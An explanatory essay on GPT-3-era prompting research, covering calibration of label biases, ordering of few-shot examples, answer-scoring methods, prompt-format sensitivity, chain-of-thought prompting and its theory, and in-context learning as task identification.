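Zhao and colleagues looked at which answers GPT-3 gave when it did badly, and described three biases.

Majority label bias is a tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the examples. If most of the example reviews are positive, the model labels too many new reviews positive. With a single example, the model often repeated its label, which explains why one example could be worse than none. The bias also affected factual questions, where the model had to complete sentences such as "Obama was born in". With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of the smaller model's answers repeated one from the examples, although a repeated answer was correct only 24.7% of the time.

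Recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, could outweigh majority label bias. When a prompt gave three positive reviews followed by one negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative. Recency bias is why the order of examples matters even when the examples stay the same.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that are frequent in its training data. DBPedia contains equal numbers of texts from its 14 categories, yet GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often the model chose a category correlated with how common the category's name was in written text, with a coefficient of 0.67. This bias helps explain why the wording of labels mattered, since replacing a label with a rarer synonym lowers its starting probability.

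These biases usually shifted the probabilities for all inputs in the same direction. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of "Positive", so the usual rule of answering "Positive" when its probability is above 0.5 mislabelled many negative reviews. But the model still tended to give positive reviews a higher probability than negative ones, so when Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.68, accuracy reached 94%.

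With that prompt, GPT-3 could separate positive reviews from negative ones, but its default answers were often wrong, so someone who read only the answers would have judged it a poor classifier. However, the researchers needed labelled reviews to find the best threshold, and a typical user of a few-shot prompt has very few labelled examples.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for a way to estimate the shift without labelled data. Their method, contextual calibration, replaces the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A":

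```
Input: Dull plot. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Wonderful cast. Sentiment: Positive
Input: N/A Sentiment:
```

An unbiased model should find "Positive" and "Negative" equally likely here. For one prompt of this kind, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The method then corrects the probabilities for real reviews with the formula:

q = softmax(Wp + b)

In this formula, p is the list of probabilities the model gives the labels, W is a matrix of weights, and b is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their order. The researchers set b to zero and W to diag(p_cf)⁻¹, where p_cf is the list of label probabilities for the content-free input. In effect, this divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A".

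Suppose the model now gives a real review a 60% probability of being positive:

| Label | Probability for "N/A" | Probability for the review | Review divided by "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.618 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Negative | 0.382 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

The uncorrected answer is "Positive". After the correction, "Negative" has the higher score, because the review made "Positive" slightly less likely than it was with no review. With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

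The researchers calibrated the model using its average probabilities for three content-free inputs, one of which was an empty string. Calibration raised the smaller GPT-3's average score on SST-2 with four examples from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the full-size model's score on DBPedia without examples from 22.0% to 59.7%. On AGNews, a test in which the model sorts news articles by topic, the smaller model scored 63.2% with calibration and no examples, compared with 43.9% for the full-size model without calibration.

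The method had little room to improve scores that were already high. With eight examples on SST-2, the full-size model's score fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%. The method also assumes that every label should be equally likely when the input contains nothing to judge, so it suits tests with similar numbers of each label better than tests where one label is rare. Sadrieh's (2026) master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, describes a later method, Batch Calibration, which estimates the bias from a batch of real, unlabeled inputs.

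Zhao and colleagues found that calibration raised the accuracy of the best, average and worst prompts and brought them closer together. Differences remained, and they did not claim that calibration made prompt engineering unnecessary. When Lu and colleagues applied calibration to the largest GPT-2 model with two examples in the prompt, accuracy rose considerably but still varied a lot with the order of the examples.

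### Choosing an order without labelled data

A user with spare labelled examples could test each order on them and keep the best. Lu and colleagues wanted a method for users who had none to spare. They had noticed that most bad orders led the model to give one label far too often, so they looked for orders that produced a more even mix. The method has four steps:

1. Put the examples in each possible order, and let the model continue each prompt with new examples of its own.
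2. Collect the sentences it writes and discard the labels, which may be wrong.
3. Use each order as a prompt to label all the collected sentences.
4. Score each order by the entropy of the labels, and keep the orders with the highest scores.

Entropy measures how evenly the labels are spread. The researchers called this score global entropy, or GlobalE:

GlobalE = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of the sentences that receive label v. If an order leads the model to label 90% of the sentences positive and 10% negative, its GlobalE is 0.33, using natural logarithms. An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two labels.

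They also tried local entropy, or LocalE, which averages the entropy of the model's probabilities for each sentence. It gives low scores to orders that make the model very confident about every sentence, which can be a sign of bias. On average over 11 datasets, GlobalE improved accuracy by 13% and LocalE by 9.6%. These are relative gains, so a 13% gain would raise a score of 60% to about 68%.

GlobalE was better at avoiding bad orders than at finding the best ones. For the smaller GPT-3 on SST-2, the four orders it selected averaged 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, compared with 78.0% and 10.7 points for all orders. The four highest-scoring orders averaged 89.8%. This gap is expected because GlobalE ignores whether the labels are correct, so a prompt that led the model to assign labels at random, in equal numbers, would get the highest possible score.

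Some models did badly on a task whatever order the examples were in. On CB, the smaller GPT-3 averaged 50.4%, and even its four best orders averaged only 52.5%. Always giving the most common label would have scored 51.8%. Lu and colleagues suggested that a model of that size may have no good prompt for such a task. The full-size GPT-3 averaged 75.1% on CB, and GlobalE raised this to 79.9%.

### Correct answers in other words

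Multiple-choice scoring can also hide what a model has learned. Researchers often take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3. But Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that a model spreads its probability over every possible text, including many ways of saying the same thing, while the test lists only one wording of each answer.

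In their example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The right answer is "Whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little of the remaining probability, so a more common word such as "Puddle" can get more. The researchers called this surface form competition, because different wordings, or surface forms, of one idea compete for the same probability.

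They proposed a score similar to the correction that Brown and colleagues had used on three datasets, but with a neutral text chosen for each test:

PMI_DC = log [P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain text)]

PMI_DC (domain conditional pointwise mutual information) scores each answer by how much the question raises its probability, compared with its probability after the domain text alone. The domain text is a short phrase that fits any question in the test, such as "? the answer is:". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question raises the probability of "Puddle" from 0.001 to 0.002, and that of "Whirlpool bath" from 0.00002 to 0.0004. "Puddle" is still five times as likely, but the question has only doubled its probability and has multiplied that of "Whirlpool bath" by 20, so PMI_DC selects "Whirlpool bath".

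The table shows the full-size GPT-3's percentage accuracy on five tests, with no examples in the prompt. Length-normalised scoring is the per-token average that Brown and colleagues usually used.

| Test | Raw probability | Length-normalised | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
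| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Every column used the same model, but the choice of scoring method made a difference of almost 25 points on OpenBookQA, as large as many of the differences between prompts. PMI_DC did best on most of the study's 16 datasets, but worst of the three methods on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag.

Holtzman and colleagues suggested a reason for the HellaSwag result. GPT-2 wrote the test's wrong endings, and many of them are on topic but strange in themselves. An ending's probability on its own therefore helps identify the right answer, and PMI_DC removes much of that information by dividing by this probability. On ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, and raw probability favours those.

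To test their explanation, the researchers reversed the questions in COPA. A question might give "The bar closed because" and ask whether "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM" is the better ending. In the reversed version, each option comes first, and the model scores the same ending, "the bar closed", after both. Different wordings can no longer compete, so if competition had been lowering the scores, choosing answers by raw probability should be more accurate on the reversed questions. Accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the full-size GPT-3, where it went from 85.2% to 83.6%. The researchers read the results as support for their explanation and noted that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have lowered the scores, but even so the support is weak.

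Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) later tested the explanation more directly in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They added up the probabilities that a model assigns to all the listed options. The remainder is the most that other wordings could have. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of this belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable. Competition between wordings can change the answer only if the remainder is at least as large as the gap between the top two options.

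The researchers then reduced the probability that models gave to answers outside the options by listing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples. With lettered options and one example, all six models tested gave almost all their probability to the options. If competition had been the main cause of errors, accuracy should have risen for every model. It rose for two strong models trained to follow instructions, but stayed about the same for the full-size GPT-3 base model. The smaller GPT-3 model Curie and Meta's OPT 30B were most accurate when the options received the least probability.

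This result makes it unlikely that competition was the main cause of errors for all these models. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because a base model may be worse at choosing from a list than at continuing a plain question, which could cancel any benefit of listing the options. PMI_DC improved accuracy whenever the prompt left out the options, but that may be because dividing by an answer's general probability also corrects for common token bias, whether or not synonyms compete.

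PMI_DC generally lowered accuracy for the strongest instruction-trained models. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommended it only for base models, with a prompt that leaves out the answer options. For instruction-trained models, they recommended listing the options with letters and using the uncorrected probabilities.

### Sensitivity in later models

Prompt sensitivity still looked like a serious problem in 2023. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after "Answer". For Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, the gap between the best and worst formats reached 76 points on one task. The median gap was much smaller, at 7.5 points across the study's open models, with ten formats per task, and 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

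Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so comparing models in a single format could mislead. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, a different format reversed the result by at least two points about 14% of the time. Format still mattered with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They tested seven instruction-trained models with 12 versions of each prompt, which differed in wording and answer format. One scoring method compared the probabilities of the answer options, as in many earlier studies. In the other, the model wrote a reply and a second language model judged whether it matched the correct answer. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science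 questions, ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when a second model judged the written replies.

The scoring may therefore account for some of the variation in studies such as the one by Sclar and colleagues, who mainly compared the probabilities of options. These results don't show how much, because Hua and colleagues tested newer models and different changes to the prompt. They also found that a strict scoring program need not make results less stable. On a mathematics test, a program that recognised equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judging model's.

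Individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues asked people to check the replies to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73% of the questions, the reply was either right in all 12 versions of the prompt or wrong in all 12. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, this was true of only 52%. For the rest, the wording sometimes determined whether the model was right. Such changes can largely cancel out in a test score, but they matter to a user who asks a question only once.

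Sadrieh's thesis reports a similar pattern in four fairly small models. On average, 54% of the variation in results for single questions came from which wording was paired with which question, and one wording was rarely the best or worst for all questions. This is evidence from only one thesis, but if the pattern holds more widely, a user could not find one wording that works best for every question in a task.

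The order of examples still matters, though usually less than in the 2021 experiments. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5, using 8 to 28 examples per prompt. Reordering the examples produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and replacing them with other examples produced 2.3. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten random orders would typically be about 6 points apart. An order that worked well on one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

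*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models by measuring how much a small change to the prompt alters the way its parts combine to affect the output. Larger models and models with further training were less sensitive, and including solved examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. This is compatible with the 2023 results, in which none of these factors completely removed the effect. The 2025 and 2026 studies did not include the strongest commercial models of 2026, so they do not show how sensitive those models are.

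## Why did asking for intermediate steps help?

A language model that answers a question immediately has to work out the answer in a single pass through its network. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use each result in the next step. In 2022, adding one sentence to the prompt raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. That model had already been trained further to follow instructions, and the original GPT-3 gained much less from the same sentence.

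### From AI Dungeon to chain of thought

Players of AI Dungeon found the method before researchers named it. In this text adventure, the player types an action and a language model continues the story. The game began using a GPT-3 model in mid-2020, and players on the message board 4chan found that its characters could work through a sum if asked to explain it. Gwern Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography of the subject, lists several of their posts from 2020. In one, players talk to Holo, a character from a series of Japanese novels. In another, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo* does arithmetic.

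The earliest exactly dated entries in Branwen's list are two posts from 17 July 2020 by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid, who used dialogues in AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 break problems into steps. In one, the user reported that GPT-3 could also try possible answers one after another, as a program does in a loop. The list runs from newest to oldest and places the 4chan threads below these posts, which implies that the threads came first, but it gives only the year for them.

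Other fictional characters also skipped the intermediate steps at times, like the silent von Neumann in the Expert Generator story. One player tried to get characters to balance brackets, and offered one of them $1,000 to learn. GPT-3 usually wrote a sentence such as "Bob writes the answer on the blackboard", then wrote that Bob was correct.

Zachary Robertson ran a longer experiment that summer, trying to get GPT-3 to add up a list by recursion, which means adding the first item to the sum of the rest. GPT-3 explained the first step badly, then recovered after further prompting. Robertson eventually used two separate copies of the dialogue, one to pick out the first item and one to keep the running total. The method worked for short sums but made mistakes with larger numbers, and he nearly gave up several times while looking for prompts. Someone who pasted his opening question into AI Dungeon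 got little more than advice to use a function called "recursive_sum()".

Another reader predicted that the most widely shared demonstrations would be those that best hid how much the human had contributed through the prompt, but thought Robertson's did this only a little. GPT-3 itself had suggested the two parts of the method, although Robertson had told it there were two and had helped it along. The experiment is therefore some evidence that GPT-3 could break a problem down, but not that it could do so without guidance.

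Reynolds and McDonell credited both Robertson and KaryoKleptid, and looked for wording that would get the model to divide a problem into steps itself, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They argued that such prompts should work because GPT-3 was poor at predicting text when a lot of "silent reasoning" happens between one token and the next. A writer may think for several minutes before putting down a number, and none of that thinking appears in the text. Reynolds and McDonell showed the prompt on a simple arithmetic problem but did not measure its effect.

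Nye and colleagues (2021) took a different route in *Show Your Work*. They trained models to write intermediate results on what they called a scratchpad. Wei and colleagues (2022) then got a similar effect without training, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that gave the method its usual name. They used few-shot prompts in which each demonstration included the working as well as the answer:

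```
Problem: A box holds 6 eggs. Ana buys 4 boxes and breaks 3 eggs. How many are left?
Solution: 4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. 24 − 3 = 21. The answer is 21.
```

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, when given eight demonstrations like this. It solved 17.9% with ordinary demonstrations.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the demonstrations and kept only the phrase "Let's think step by step." The idea of asking for steps was about two years old by then, and Reynolds and McDonell had already published a very similar sentence. Kojima and colleagues contributed the measurements, which covered 12 sets of questions and 17 models.

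### One sum, worked both ways

GPT-3 computes the probabilities for the next token by passing the text through a stack of layers, 96 in the full-size model. Each layer works on the results of the layer below it. When each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in one pass, and that number is the same for harder questions.

A word problem might read, "A cinema has 14 rows of 23 seats. At one showing, 87 seats are empty, and everyone present has paid 6 dollars. How much did the cinema take?" The cinema has 322 seats, so 235 people came and it took 1,410 dollars.

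| Way of answering | Text just before the model writes a number | Calculation still to do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The answer is | (14 × 23 − 87) × 6 |
| In steps | 14 × 23 = | 14 × 23 |
| | 322 − 87 = | 322 − 87 |
| | 235 × 6 = | 235 × 6 |

A model that answers immediately has to do all three operations before it writes anything, because even the first digit of the answer depends on all of them. If it works in steps, it does only one operation at a time. Once it has written "322", that number is part of the text, and the next pass can use it from the first layer onwards.

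The written number matters because, at each token, a layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. If a result appears only near the top of the stack, lower layers can't use it at later tokens unless the model writes it down.

The training data probably also helped. Each line of a worked solution follows from the previous one by a small step, so it is easier to learn to predict than an answer that comes directly after the problem.

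Writing out the steps can also introduce errors. An early mistake can make all the later steps wrong, and a longer answer gives the model more chances to make one.

### What the formal results prove

Computer scientists have proved versions of this argument for transformers, the type of network GPT-3 uses. The proofs cover what happens as problems get longer while the number of layers stays the same.

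Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. To answer these problems directly, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's length. A transformer of constant size can solve the same problems if it writes out the steps. The claim about direct answers depends on an unproved assumption about computational complexity that most specialists believe.

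How much a transformer gains from intermediate steps depends on how many it can write. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can do any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, such as following five cups through a long series of swaps. If it grows as a power of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a power of the length. The last two results hold for a slightly modified transformer.

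GPT-3 may still have been able to solve the cinema problem without intermediate steps. Three operations may well fit into 96 layers, and the theorems rule out direct answers only for problems that keep getting longer. The theorems also prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, so a model that is allowed to write steps may still write the wrong ones.

### "Let's think step by step"

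Kojima and colleagues used two prompts for each question. The first was the question followed by "Let's think step by step." The model then wrote its working. The second prompt repeated the first, along with the working, and added a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". For comparison, they gave the model the question and a similar cue without any working. In both cases the software always chose the most likely token, so the scores did not depend on random sampling.

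Most of the tests used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had already been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further on instructions paired with good responses. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. MultiArith contains word problems that need several operations, and AddSub contains simpler ones. The last-letters task is to join the final letters of four names, and the coin task is to work out whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone.

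| Test | Answer at once | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Last letters | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Coin | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| AddSub | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The phrase helped only with problems that need several steps. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell slightly. The model's reasoning was often sensible, but the model sometimes chose several options instead of one. Asked what a person needs to get in shape, it listed exercise, a healthy diet and sleep, then gave three of the five options as its answer. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) later reported a similar pattern, with most of the benefit in mathematics and symbolic problems.

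The size of a gain also depended on how the researchers asked for the direct answer. Guessing should get about half of the coin questions right, so a score of 12.8% suggests that many answers were not in the expected form. With the plainer cue "The answer is", direct answers scored 53.8%, and adding the step-by-step phrase raised the score to 87.8%. More than half of the apparent gain on that test therefore came from a poor baseline. The arithmetic results hold up better, since the MultiArith score still rose from 22.7% to 79.3% with the plainer cue.

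Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, again with text-davinci-002. Some of them were:

| Phrase | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
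| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

Reynolds and McDonell's sentence from 2021 did nearly as well as "Let's think step by step", and so did the single word "First". Adding "step by step" to "Let's think" raised the score by 21 points. This was one test with one model, so small differences between the best phrases may not hold on other tasks.

### What happened with the original GPT-3

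The jump from 17.7% to 78.7% came from text-davinci-002, a later model with further training, though people often cite it as a fact about GPT-3. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original models. The table shows percentage accuracy on MultiArith. For the last two columns, the prompt contained eight solved examples, first with answers only and then with the working written out.

| Model | Answer at once | With the phrase | Examples, answers only | Examples with working |
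|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 (instruction-tuned) | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

With the phrase, the full-size GPT-3 solved almost six times as many problems as before, but it still failed on four out of five. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it solved 44.3%. A user in 2020 who asked for answers directly would have seen the model solve about one problem in thirty, even though it could solve nearly half with a better prompt. To get that result, the user would have needed to write out the eight solutions, because the phrase alone produced less than half of the improvement.

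The phrase helped the instruction-tuned models much more. It is hard to know why, because OpenAI had not published full details of their training. The further training may have included worked solutions, or it may have made the models better at doing what a prompt asks. Kojima and colleagues argued that OpenAI's description of the data showed no special preparation for multi-step reasoning. Their results for PaLM are better evidence that the effect does not depend on instruction tuning, because PaLM was a base model. The phrase raised its score from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

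Model size mattered more. The three smaller GPT-3 models gained less than one point from the phrase or did slightly worse with it, and GPT-2 and several other models with up to 13 billion parameters did no better.

### Revealed ability or extra computation?

One possible explanation is that GPT-3 could already reason through a sum, and the phrase brought out that ability. Another is that the phrase made the model write more text, and the extra computation, with another pass through the network for each added token, gave it an ability it had lacked.

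Extra text alone does not seem to have been enough. The irrelevant remark about a restaurant gave the model the same opportunity to write before answering, but accuracy did not change. The comparison is imperfect because Kojima and colleagues did not hold the length of the output constant, and the model may have written less after the remark. However, small models could also write before answering, and their accuracy barely improved.

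The content of the steps also mattered. Kojima and colleagues read 50 of text-davinci-002's correct answers to MultiArith problems and found that the steps were also correct in 94% of them. In 50 wrong answers, they found that the model sometimes reached the right result and then kept going. In one problem, a group of 15 people, including 8 children, ate at a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and children ate free. The model correctly calculated that the seven adults would pay $35, then added the eight children to the bill and answered $43. The final answer followed the written steps even when they went wrong, as one would expect if the model was using them to calculate it.

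*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) gives the most direct evidence that models did not need a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to work through a problem. Wang and Zhou gave models plain questions with no request for steps. When the software always picked the most likely token, the reply was often a bare answer, which was often wrong. They then started the reply with the second most likely first token, then the third, and so on, and let the model continue normally from each. Some of these replies contained step-by-step working, and the models tended to be more confident of the answers that came at the end of it. So the models already gave some probability to working the problem out. The phrase makes that kind of reply more likely, just as the label "English:" made a translation more likely.

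This only partly supports the first description. The alternative replies also contained written steps, so Wang and Zhou's result does not show that a model could have done the same calculation in one pass. Similarly, a person may be able to multiply 347 by 86 on paper but not in their head. Reminding them to use paper does not teach them multiplication, but they still need the paper to get the answer. The best reading of the evidence is that the phrase led GPT-3 to use a method it had already learned, and that the written steps supplied computation that a direct answer would have lacked.

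A model's score for immediate answers can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to what the model can do. The multiple-choice scoring that Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3, for example, doesn't allow the model to write any intermediate steps.

There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding computation. When Kojima and colleagues had PaLM write 40 separate solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common final answer, its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 70.1%. The model's parameters and the phrase were the same, but the test used about 40 times as much computation. Whether 43% or 70% is PaLM's "real" ability depends on how much computation we allow it.

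### Models that write the steps anyway

Since 2024, developers have trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length before they answer, so users no longer have to ask for intermediate steps. There is a separate dispute over how much ability this training adds and how much it only brings out. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open math problem in a single attempt in May 2026, but says the science of how such models reason is far from settled.

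Asking a model to "think step by step" now helps much less. *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, tested the request on very difficult science questions. For models without special training in reasoning, it generally raised the average score a little, but it also made answers more variable and sometimes caused errors on questions the model would otherwise have got right. Many of these models already wrote out steps without being asked, so the request made little difference to them. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to reply. The request can still matter when something else in the prompt, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter, would stop a non-reasoning model from writing out its steps.

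The single-pass limit may be changing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays, via TechCrunch, a report from The Information that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth. A network of this kind generally runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can take more steps without writing them out. If the report is right, a model like Astra could do internally some of the working that GPT-3 could do only by writing it out.

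## Did examples in the prompt teach the task or identify it?

Examples in the prompt mostly identified the task. A few translated sentences could not have taught GPT-3 French, and a few solved quiz questions could not have supplied the answers to others. In tests, larger models could also learn new rules from examples, but the rules were simple and usually relied on distinctions the models had already learned in training.

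The title of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, suggests that the model learned tasks from the examples in its prompt. Reynolds and McDonell argued that it often did not, and that the examples mainly helped it find a task among those it had already learned, which they called "task location".

Brown and colleagues were more cautious in the paper than in its title, writing that it was unclear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or recognised tasks from its training. They described a range of possibilities. At one end, the training data contain examples just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of question answering. At the other end, it learns a skill from scratch. They thought GPT-3's place in this range might vary by task.

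The answer affects how to interpret a model's low score without examples. The score underestimates the model's ability if examples only identify a task it could already do, but may be accurate if they teach the model an ability it lacked.

### Translation with and without examples

Reynolds and McDonell tested their claim by translating French into English with Babbage and Curie, two smaller models in the GPT-3 family. They compared three prompts, which were OpenAI's format, the "French:" and "English:" labels, and the "master translator" prompt. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how much a translation's words and short phrases overlap with those of a human translation.

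| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language labels | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language labels | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the labels alone beat OpenAI's format with ten examples by more than five points. Adding ten examples to the labels raised the score by only 0.1. On Babbage, OpenAI's format with ten examples did slightly better than the labels alone but slightly worse than the master translator prompt.

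Adding a single example to the labelled prompt lowered its score on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story, so the example's content affected the next translation. This is much easier to explain if examples are evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing than if they teach the task.

The experiment covered only one language pair in one direction and did not include the full-size GPT-3. OpenAI had also published higher scores for its own format, including 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, above anything Reynolds and McDonell obtained. The API did not let them test a prompt that long. The result shows that a better zero-shot prompt could replace ten examples, but not that it could replace 64.

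Their scores with OpenAI's format were also lower than the published ones. With one example, Curie scored 24.1, while OpenAI had reported 31.4 for the 13-billion-parameter model they took to be Curie. They suggested that OpenAI had changed the API or used settings it had not described. A later estimate puts Curie at 6.7 billion parameters, so they may have matched the models wrongly, but that would not explain the gap, because OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model had scored 31.6 with one example.

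Even the 64 examples in OpenAI's longest prompts filled only a page or two. They might show the model which style of translation scores well on the test, but the vocabulary and grammar had to come from training. Brown and colleagues wrote that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining".

### Facts that the examples did not contain

The full-size GPT-3's results on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, support the same conclusion. Its accuracy nearly tripled, from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with many. A solved question about who wrote a novel doesn't help answer which river flows through Vienna, so GPT-3 must already have stored most of the facts behind its extra correct answers.

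Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data, and that the examples helped it adapt. GPT-3 gained less from examples on TriviaQA, about 7 points, which fits this explanation if the style of those questions was more familiar. Some of the gain on WebQuestions may come from better guesses, because examples show what sort of answer to give. But guessing is unlikely to explain a 27-point rise on questions with so many possible answers.

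### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave task location a mathematical form. They started from the fact that documents tend to keep to one subject and structure. A short biography, for instance, often gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict such a text well, a model has to infer its underlying pattern, which they called a concept.

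A prompt might read "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the first two lines make it likely that the text follows the pattern of names and nationalities, and the model already knows how to continue that pattern. Its probability for an output is:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

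This is the earlier formula with concepts in place of kinds of documents. In this account, examples work by changing p(concept | prompt), the probability of each concept given the prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt initially has a 5% chance of being a list of translations, and that each example is ten times as likely to appear in such a list as in any other text. The odds start at 5 to 95. One example raises them to 50 to 95, or a 34% chance, and each further example multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose also that the model translates correctly 70% of the time when the text is a translation list, and produces the right words 2% of the time otherwise.

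| Examples | Probability of a translation list, % | Probability of a correct translation, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 34 | 25 |
| 2 | 84 | 59 |
| 3 | 98 | 69 |

The model's skill at translation is the same in every row, and only the probability that it uses that skill changes. Someone who saw only the last column might therefore think the model was learning to translate. More examples would bring the score closer to 70% but never above it.

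Xie and colleagues proved that this process can work even though prompts are strange documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples misleads the model a little about what it is reading. They showed that if each example carries more information about the right concept than the joins obscure, the model's answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. After n examples, the evidence for a wrong concept relative to the right one is:

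exp(n × r)

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one, averaged over the examples. In the invented case, r is the logarithm of 1/10, or about −2.3. As long as r stays below zero, the weight of the wrong concept shrinks towards zero.

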